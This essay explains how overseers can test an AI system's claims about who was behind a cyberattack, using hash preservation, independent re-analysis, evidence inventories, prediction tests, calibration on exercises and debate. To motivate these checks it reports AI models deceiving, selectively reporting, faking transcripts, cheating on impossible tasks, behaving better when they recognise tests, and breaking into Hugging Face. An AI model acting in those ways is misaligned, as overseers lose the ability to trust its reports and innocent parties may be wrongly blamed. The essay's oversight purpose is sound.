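Models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, even when those people are wrong. This tendency, called sycophancy, is well documented. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models changed their answers to agree in 58% of cases. Many of those changes were improvements, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

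Those models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. But a model can rework a mathematics problem when somebody objects to its answer, while the evidence about who is behind a cyberattack often fits several suspects, which makes it easier to justify whichever one the reader prefers.

More recently, Anthropic replayed the record of Mythos 5's intrusion, stopped at various points and asked the model whether its actions might be harming real systems. The model admitted possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. The difference suggests that the model's answer depended partly on who was expected to read it, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large, and the question was about the model's own conduct, not an outside attacker's.

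An official who asks "Was it Iran?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Who was it?" These studies did not test this directly. If it happens, it would make false flags more effective, because a forger might frame the suspect the official already has in mind. The planted evidence and the model's tendency to agree would then both favour the same wrong answer.

### Aims of its own

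The most serious possibility is that a model has a goal its developers never intended and lies about an attacker to pursue it. It might start a quarrel between two countries, for example, or turn suspicion away from an outsider who was helping it. This is hypothetical. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows models acting deceptively or recklessly, but mostly to complete tasks people had given them.

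*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (OpenAI and Apollo Research, 2025) tested models in situations that gave them an incentive to act covertly, for instance by withholding relevant information. OpenAI's o3 did so in 13% of the tests. Training against this behaviour reduced the rate to 0.4%, but the trained models also identified the situations as tests more often, which may explain some of the improvement.

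In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they detect when they are being evaluated. If they behave better because they detect evaluations, good test results are weak evidence of how they would behave in a real investigation.

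Anthropic's system cards, its reports on each model's abilities and behaviour, had described milder versions of these problems. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical, then found excuses for joining a price-fixing scheme, which also served its task.

A model might invent a culprit just to complete its task, without having any long-term goal. According to METR, the designers of OpenAI's test estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. An AI investigator may often have an impossible task too, because the evidence in many real cases doesn't identify anyone. If its developers reward it for naming a culprit and treat "we cannot tell" as a failure, it has a reason to fake the missing evidence. No one has reported this happening in an attribution,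 but it requires fewer assumptions beyond what METR observed than the other ways a model might come to deceive an overseer.

### What a misleading claim may contain

Whatever the reason, an AI system can mislead in four main ways, some much easier to discover than others. In the earlier port example, the system's goal is to blame group X, but the logs show that the intruder used a password stolen by a different group.

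| Form | What the system does | What it leaves to find |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | Reports a connection to X's server that never happened | The port's original logs contain no such connection |
| Selective reporting | Leaves out the stolen password | The password is still in the logs |
| Distorted weighting | Mentions the password but dismisses it as a trick by X | Only a weak argument, since every fact is true and present |
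| Overstated certainty | Calls X "very likely" when the evidence supports "likely" | Nothing in one case, perhaps a pattern over many |

Inventing evidence is the riskiest approach for the AI because the evidence has to agree with everything else. In one of the faked transcripts that METR found, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed a word and then paused, but the record showed a different word and no pause. An AI that also holds the only copy of the logs may be able to remove such inconsistencies.

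Mythos 5 gave a clear example of distorted weighting of evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model, piece by piece, the evidence it had encountered during its intrusion. The copies judged that 79% of this evidence probably came from real systems. During the intrusion, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it instead concluded that they were part of the exercise. An investigator could similarly interpret every sign that group X was innocent as evidence of X's deception.

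This kind of reasoning can persuade readers even though it leaves nothing out. In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the incident because it also accepted the reasoning. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A system can therefore give its overseers a badly distorted argument without planning to deceive them.

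The model's stated certainty was no more reliable. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was continuing in that case, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new evidence.

### A source that nobody could question

Intelligence agencies have made a serious mistake of this kind with a human source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball described mobile factories for biological weapons. Germany's intelligence service interviewed him and refused to give the Americans direct access. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed nearly 100 reports based on what he said. In 2005, a US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile factories had come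 from him, and that he had made it up.

American analysts could not properly question Curveball before the invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon service passed on his reports without checking whether he was reliable, and a hundred reports from one man could look like a large body of evidence. In October 2002, the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of the supposed factories. Some CIA officers had doubts, and that autumn a representative of the foreign service privately warned one of them that Curveball might have made up his story, but the estimate did not change. CIA officers finally interviewed him in 2004, a year after the invasion, and found that his story was not credible.

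An overseer with a thousand pages of AI analysis has a similar problem, since the volume adds nothing if the system is wrong about the original evidence. Unlike the Americans, who had to wait years for an interview, an overseer can question an AI system immediately and as often as they like. But Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning, and its answers changed with the wording and the supposed audience, so being able to question it would not have been enough to settle whether to believe it.

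### Why a mistake is still the likelier explanation

METR's investigators caught many ordinary errors by GPT-5.6 Sol but no specific lies. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Lies are harder to catch than errors, so the model may still have lied, but the finding fits the view that AI systems' wrong answers are usually mistakes rather than lies.

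Suppose 1% of systems are deceptive and always name the wrong attacker, while honest ones are wrong a third of the time. Of 1,000 attributions, 10 would then be lies, 330 would be honest mistakes and 660 would be correct. An overseer who ignored all 1,000 to avoid the 10 lies would also lose the 660 correct answers. But the lies would probably be concentrated in cases where a system had something to hide, and those could be among the most important.

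Ignoring AI systems would have hurt Hugging Face's response to the break-in. AI-based monitoring first alerted the company, and AI analysis reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. METR has doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it says its own investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff correctly traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but advised that there was no need to stop them. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

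## How can overseers test an AI system's attribution claim?

Most tests of an AI system's attribution claim can catch both lies and mistakes, so an overseer doesn't have to decide which it is before testing. The tests work better on some parts of a claim than on others.

| Part of the claim | What an overseer can check | Who can do it, with what access | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Whether the files and log entries exist and match the description | Any analyst who has the original files and logs | Whether the attacker planted or altered them |
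| Links between them | Whether two attacks really share a feature, and how many unrelated attacks share it too | Analysts with a large malware library or network records, mostly at security companies | Who else had the shared tool |
| Named group | Whether the links fit this group better than others | Analysts who have tracked the group for years | Whether somebody imitated it |
| Sponsor | Whether payments, intercepts or informants tie the group to a government | Mostly police and intelligence agencies, with warrants or secret sources | What orders the group had, if any |
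| Stated certainty | How often the system was right before when it was equally sure | Anyone with a set of solved cases | Whether this case resembles them |

Analysts can accept one part of an attribution claim and reject another. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment to release them. Symantec's Vikram Thakur told Fortune (2017) that the company had very high confidence in a link to people associated with the Lazarus Group, because whoever wrote WannaCry must have had access to the group's source code. But Thakur did not think a state had run the operation, partly because the code had so many flaws. The NSA linked the attack to North Korea. Schneier (2017), in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, was sceptical but open to persuasion, and wanted more detail than the agency was likely to release. An overseer could reasonably have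 accepted the link to the Lazarus Group and left open whether a state was behind the attack.

### Preserve the originals first

An AI system that holds the only copy of the logs could change them, by accident or on purpose. The victim's staff should therefore copy the disks and logs before the system gets access, and calculate a hash of each copy. Changing even one character in a log changes its hash, so anyone can recalculate the hash later to check whether the log is still the same. The staff also need to send the hashes to someone outside, such as a regulator, because anyone who can edit both a log and its stored hash can make them match.

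The same applies to an AI company's records, which may concern its own conduct. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outside body that holds hashes of these records can at least detect later changes to them.

Investigators often add a digital signature to a hash, using cryptography to show who vouched for it and, with a trusted clock, when. Some of that cryptography may now be unsafe. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet, but did not say which. Many signatures depend on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, and Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects both (quoted in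 Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so investigators can sign new evidence with a method from those standards. A newer method isn't necessarily safer, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. As a useful backup that doesn't rely on signatures, investigators can also give the hashes to several organisations on the first day.

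None of this makes the evidence true. A hash of the Olympic Destroyer file would have preserved its forged header perfectly.

### Repeat the analysis without the AI

People can rerun the important steps with ordinary tools. If a system reports that malware contacted a certain server, an analyst can search the preserved firewall logs for the address. A search program gives the same result every time, no matter who is suspected.

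Overseers can't repeat a thousand pages of analysis, but they can check a random sample of the factual statements. If 5% of a report's 1,000 factual statements are false, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one statement is false, the same sample has a 6% chance of finding it, and the accusation may depend on it. So overseers should check every statement that the conclusion depends on and sample the rest.

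People also make poor checkers when they already know the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. According to Recchia and colleagues, the ideal judge has no prior opinion and doesn't know which answer the model favours. An overseer can approximate this by giving an analyst the preserved files without saying whom the AI named.

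*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes judging a series of human checks by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 40% of the time and five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for attribution, and five checks of the same doctored log are not independent.

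### Ask for the evidence that was left out

A report can mislead even if every statement in it passes those checks. Suppose an investigation produces 20 independent clues, each of which points to group X with probability 0.6 if X is guilty and 0.25 if X is innocent. An AI system reports five of them, all pointing to X.

Taken at face value, each clue has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.25, or 2.4. Five such clues have a combined ratio of 2.4⁵, or about 80, which raises a 20% suspicion of X to 95%.

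But the system may have chosen those five from all 20. The likelihood ratio then depends on how often the system could have found at least five clues to report. If X is guilty, at least five of the 20 will point to X 99.97% of the time. If X is innocent, an average of five will point to X by coincidence, and at least five will do so 58.5% of the time. The ratio is therefore 99.97 ÷ 58.5, or about 1.7, which raises the probability that X is guilty to only 30%.

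| What the overseer sees | Likelihood ratio | Belief in X, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Five clues that nobody selected, all pointing to X | 80 | 95% |
| Five clues that the AI could choose from 20 | 1.7 | 30% |
| All 20 clues, of which five point to X | 1/156 | 0.2% |
| All 20 clues, of which 12 point to X | 239 | 98% |

So the same five clues can make X the likely attacker or almost clear X, depending on the other 15. The figure of 1.7 applies if the system reports exactly five clues whenever it can. If it had 200 clues to choose from, it could nearly always find five against anyone, so those five would be almost no evidence.

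The remedy is to ask the system for an inventory of everything it examined, including evidence that points away from X, and compare it with the list of preserved files. If the inventory is too long to assess in full, the overseer can check a random sample of clues from it. Five random clues that all pointed to X would count for the full 80, because the system did not select them.

Software can help find contrary evidence. *Automated Attribution to Identified Sources (AAIS)* (Abbott, Chinta and Steinmetz, 2024) describes a prototype from Sandia National Laboratories in the US that searches documents for passages that confirm or refute a given statement. In a small trial, it never mistook a confirming passage for a refuting one or the reverse, but it missed 4 of the 12 refuting passages that a person had marked. A tool like this is useful as a second search, but it can't be relied on to show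 that an inventory is complete.

An inventory also depends on what counts as a clue. A system could list one file as three clues and combine ten log entries that contradict its claim into one. And the inventory can't include evidence from computers that nobody searched.

### Make it predict something

An overseer can test an attribution claim by asking the system to predict evidence it has not seen, which is harder than constructing a story to fit evidence it has already seen. For example, before the police get a hosting company's records, the overseer can ask the system to write down what they will contain if the suspect rented the server.

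The prediction must be one that would probably fail if X were innocent. "The customer used a false name" might be true 90% of the time if X was responsible and 85% of the time otherwise, so confirming it would barely change the odds that X was responsible. Suppose the system instead predicts that the records will contain a particular email address that X used before. If the analyst thinks they would contain it 50% of the time if X was responsible and 5% of the time otherwise, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone other than the system should estimate these percentages before the records arrive.

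The NCSC provided something close to this test of Symantec's claims about Turla when it published evidence from other victims. The evidence supported Symantec's inference that Turla had hijacked an Iranian server but contradicted its belief that Neuron was Turla's own tool.

A successful prediction doesn't rule out forgery, because someone else may have put X's old email address in the hosting company's form for investigators to find. The system may also have seen the records, or a report about them, without the overseer knowing. And many cases have no fresh records to examine.

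Overseers can also give the system new information and check whether its answer changes appropriately. In McMahon's surveillance example, a tool that called the suspect's driving evasive should withdraw that conclusion when told that somebody else was driving. An attribution system that keeps blaming X after its main clue is discredited may be justifying an answer it had already chosen.

### Score it on solved cases

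An overseer can also measure how the system performs on old cases. The accepted answers to real cases may be wrong, so the best test cases come from exercises in which the overseer's own staff attack a practice network, because the staff know who carried out the attack and which clues they planted. They can run the system on the same case with and without a planted clue. They can also swap the names of two suspects throughout the evidence and check whether the system switches its accusation to the other name, as it should if it is relying on the evidence.

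The score should account for the system's stated probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. A claim given a 90% probability scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Overseers can use the same cases to check whether the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it gives a 90% probability are true, and likewise for other probabilities.

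Old cases are a seriously flawed test because a model may have read the answers during training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three were extremely confident and correct on 27% of the questions, which Spiro treated as a sign that the answers had leaked. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, hardly better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Removing a model's most confident successes would worsen its score even if nothing had leaked, so leaked answers probably explain only part of the change. Overseers can avoid the problem by running a private exercise after the model's training has ended.

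A good score shows that the system can do the work, but not that it will do it honestly when it has a reason to lie. Suppose a system lies at random in 1% of cases. A test of 200 cases then has an 87% chance of including at least one lie. Now suppose it lies only when the evidence implicates its own developer. If no test case does, its results will look the same as those of an equally capable honest system, however many cases are added.

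The overseer can add exercises in which the evidence points to the developer, or to anyone else the system might protect. A system that fails one has revealed a bias. Passing is weaker evidence that the system is unbiased, since it may have recognised the test.

### Bring in a second model

Another AI system can read the same evidence far faster than a person, but if two systems agree, they may both be wrong for the same reason. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge the same statements. In the worst results, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

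To see how shared errors weaken a second opinion, take two models that each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim only 1% of the time (10% of 10%). When errors are correlated, the rate is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is each model's error rate and *r* is the correlation. One of the methods that Gorbett and colleagues used found a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With *p* at 10%, these give 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a model from another company helps a little, but both figures are several times the 1% that people might expect.

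The same pattern appears in forecasting, where the errors of Spiro's three models, all from competing companies, had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The companies train their models on much of the same public text, including security reports relevant to attribution. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar mistakes than weaker ones, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as capabilities improved. Adding more models doesn't help much. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

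An overseer can catch some shared errors by asking each model separately whether X carried out the attack and whether someone other than X did. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. But if both models consistently blame the wrong group, their answers won't contain a contradiction.

Instead of having AI systems vote, overseers can have two of them defend opposing answers in a debate and let a judge decide between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known facts about science and technology. The share of human judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Their accuracy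 fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight given to confident judges, raised it to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance. It therefore seems wiser to have people judge a debate about an attribution than to rely on a weaker model.

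A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. It helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

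Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, and a judge can check an objection to a computer program more easily than an objection about who rented a server. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both sides also improved people's accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. In an attribution, the critic should argue for the strongest rival suspect and point to specific files that the overseer can open. If neither model has mentioned the real attacker, even a well-run debate will end with the wrong name.

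### Compare the suspects side by side

Intelligence agencies have a method for making analysts consider rival explanations, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. Analysts list every plausible explanation and all the evidence in a table, and mark how well each item fits each explanation. They discard evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then choose the explanation with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

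This scoring rule can favor an explanation that hardly any evidence supports. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence, each rated from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). One explanation has four ratings of 2 and one of −2. Another has one rating of 1, three of 0 and one of −1. The method counts only the negative ratings, so it ranks the second explanation higher.

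Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had to work out which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. The half who had just received training in the method and used it were slightly less accurate than the others. After the analysts had finished, the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. The gain could be smaller in an actual case, because the task supplied exact probabilities for every clue, which real investigators never have. Averaging the answers of several AI models would probably help less, because their errors are more alike.

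The method may not correct partisanship either. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with relevant knowledge a summary of a criminal case and told them which side had hired them. Participants hired by the defence put more weight on evidence that undermined the accusation than those hired by the other side did, and using the method made no significant difference. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that the table's usual layout may not be the most helpful one.

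Two analyses of WannaCry show how much an attribution can depend on which suspects are considered. The security firm Digital Shadows compared four broad explanations, none of which specifically named Lazarus. ReliaQuest, which now owns the firm, says the analysts favoured either an unskilled criminal or a state that wanted to discredit the NSA. Stirparo (2017), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, WCry and Lazarus (ACH part 2)*, found an arithmetic error in their table and added three explanations. One of the added explanations then ranked first, an unknown attacker who wanted to expose how many computers the NSA had broken into. Lazarus was one of three clear "losers", partly because Stirparo thought the code was too poor for the group. Symantec and the NSA, which had more evidence, linked the attack to people connected with Lazarus or North Korea.

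The table is still a convenient way to see what an AI system has considered. An overseer should write a list of suspects before reading the system's list, include "someone we haven't thought of" on it, and ignore the table's totals.

### One attack, from first statement to final report

On 9 May, in an invented country, an intruder erases the timetable database of a railway company called Northline. The rail regulator has to decide what to tell the government. Within an hour, Northline's AI system reports that "Belmark's intelligence service very likely carried out the attack, using Group K," and gives five clues. Before the report, the regulator had put the chance that Group K was responsible at 20%. Taken at face value, the clues would raise it to 95%.

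Northline's staff copied the logs and sent the hashes to the regulator before the system started work. The hashes still match, so nobody has changed the copies. But the logs have a four-hour gap because the intruder deleted some entries before the staff copied them.

An analyst who hasn't seen the system's answer repeats the work with ordinary tools. Four of the five clues are real. The fifth, that the intruder worked Belmark office hours, disappears when the analyst corrects a time zone mistake. The mistake looks ordinary, but the analyst can't be sure.

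The regulator then asks for everything the system examined. The system lists 20 independent clues. Nine point to K and 11 don't. With the same probabilities as in the earlier example, the 20 clues together give a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and raise the chance that K was responsible from 20% to 40%, less than half of what the first statement suggested. One of the omitted clues is that the intruder used a password that a criminal had offered for sale in April.

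The police are about to obtain records from the company that rented out the attacker's server. The system predicts that the customer gave an email address that K used in two earlier attacks. The analyst estimates a 50% chance of this if K is responsible and 5% if not, because few people seem to know the address. The prediction comes true, and the chance that K did it rises to 87%.

The regulator asks a second model, from another developer, to make the best case against this conclusion. It responds that a security company had sent the address to its customers in January. The analyst finds the report and confirms this. Anyone who had read it could have typed the address into the form, so the analyst raises the 5% to 20%. This lowers the prediction's ratio from 10 to 2.5, and the chance that K was responsible falls to 62%.

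The regulator's own list of suspects also includes the password seller's customers, a state imitating K, and an AI agent that nobody had told to attack Northline. The last possibility matters because traces on the server show that the intruder used a model from the developer of Northline's system. The system has a good record in the regulator's exercises, but none of those exercises involved its developer. The developer says a thief was using a customer's account, and offers a summary of its logs but not the logs.

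ODNI's standards require analysts to explain how a judgement differs from an earlier one, so the regulator's report does that too:

> On 9 May an intruder erased Northline's timetable database. Group K probably carried out the attack, but we have low confidence in this because others could have copied the main clue and four hours of logs are missing. A criminal who bought a stolen password, or another state, could also have done it. Northline's AI system first blamed Belmark's intelligence service. We do not repeat that accusation, because nothing we have examined shows who, if anyone, ordered the attack. We also removed one incorrect clue and added 11 that do not point to K. People have checked every fact our judgement depends on. The intruder used a model made by the same company as Northline's system, and that company has not let us examine its logs.

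A 62% chance is enough to justify other railway companies searching their networks for K's tools, but not enough to justify sanctions under the earlier assumptions. The companies can block the attacker's server immediately, regardless of who rented it. The regulator's most useful next step is to get the developer's logs, which could show whether a person directed the agent and, if so, what that person asked it to do.
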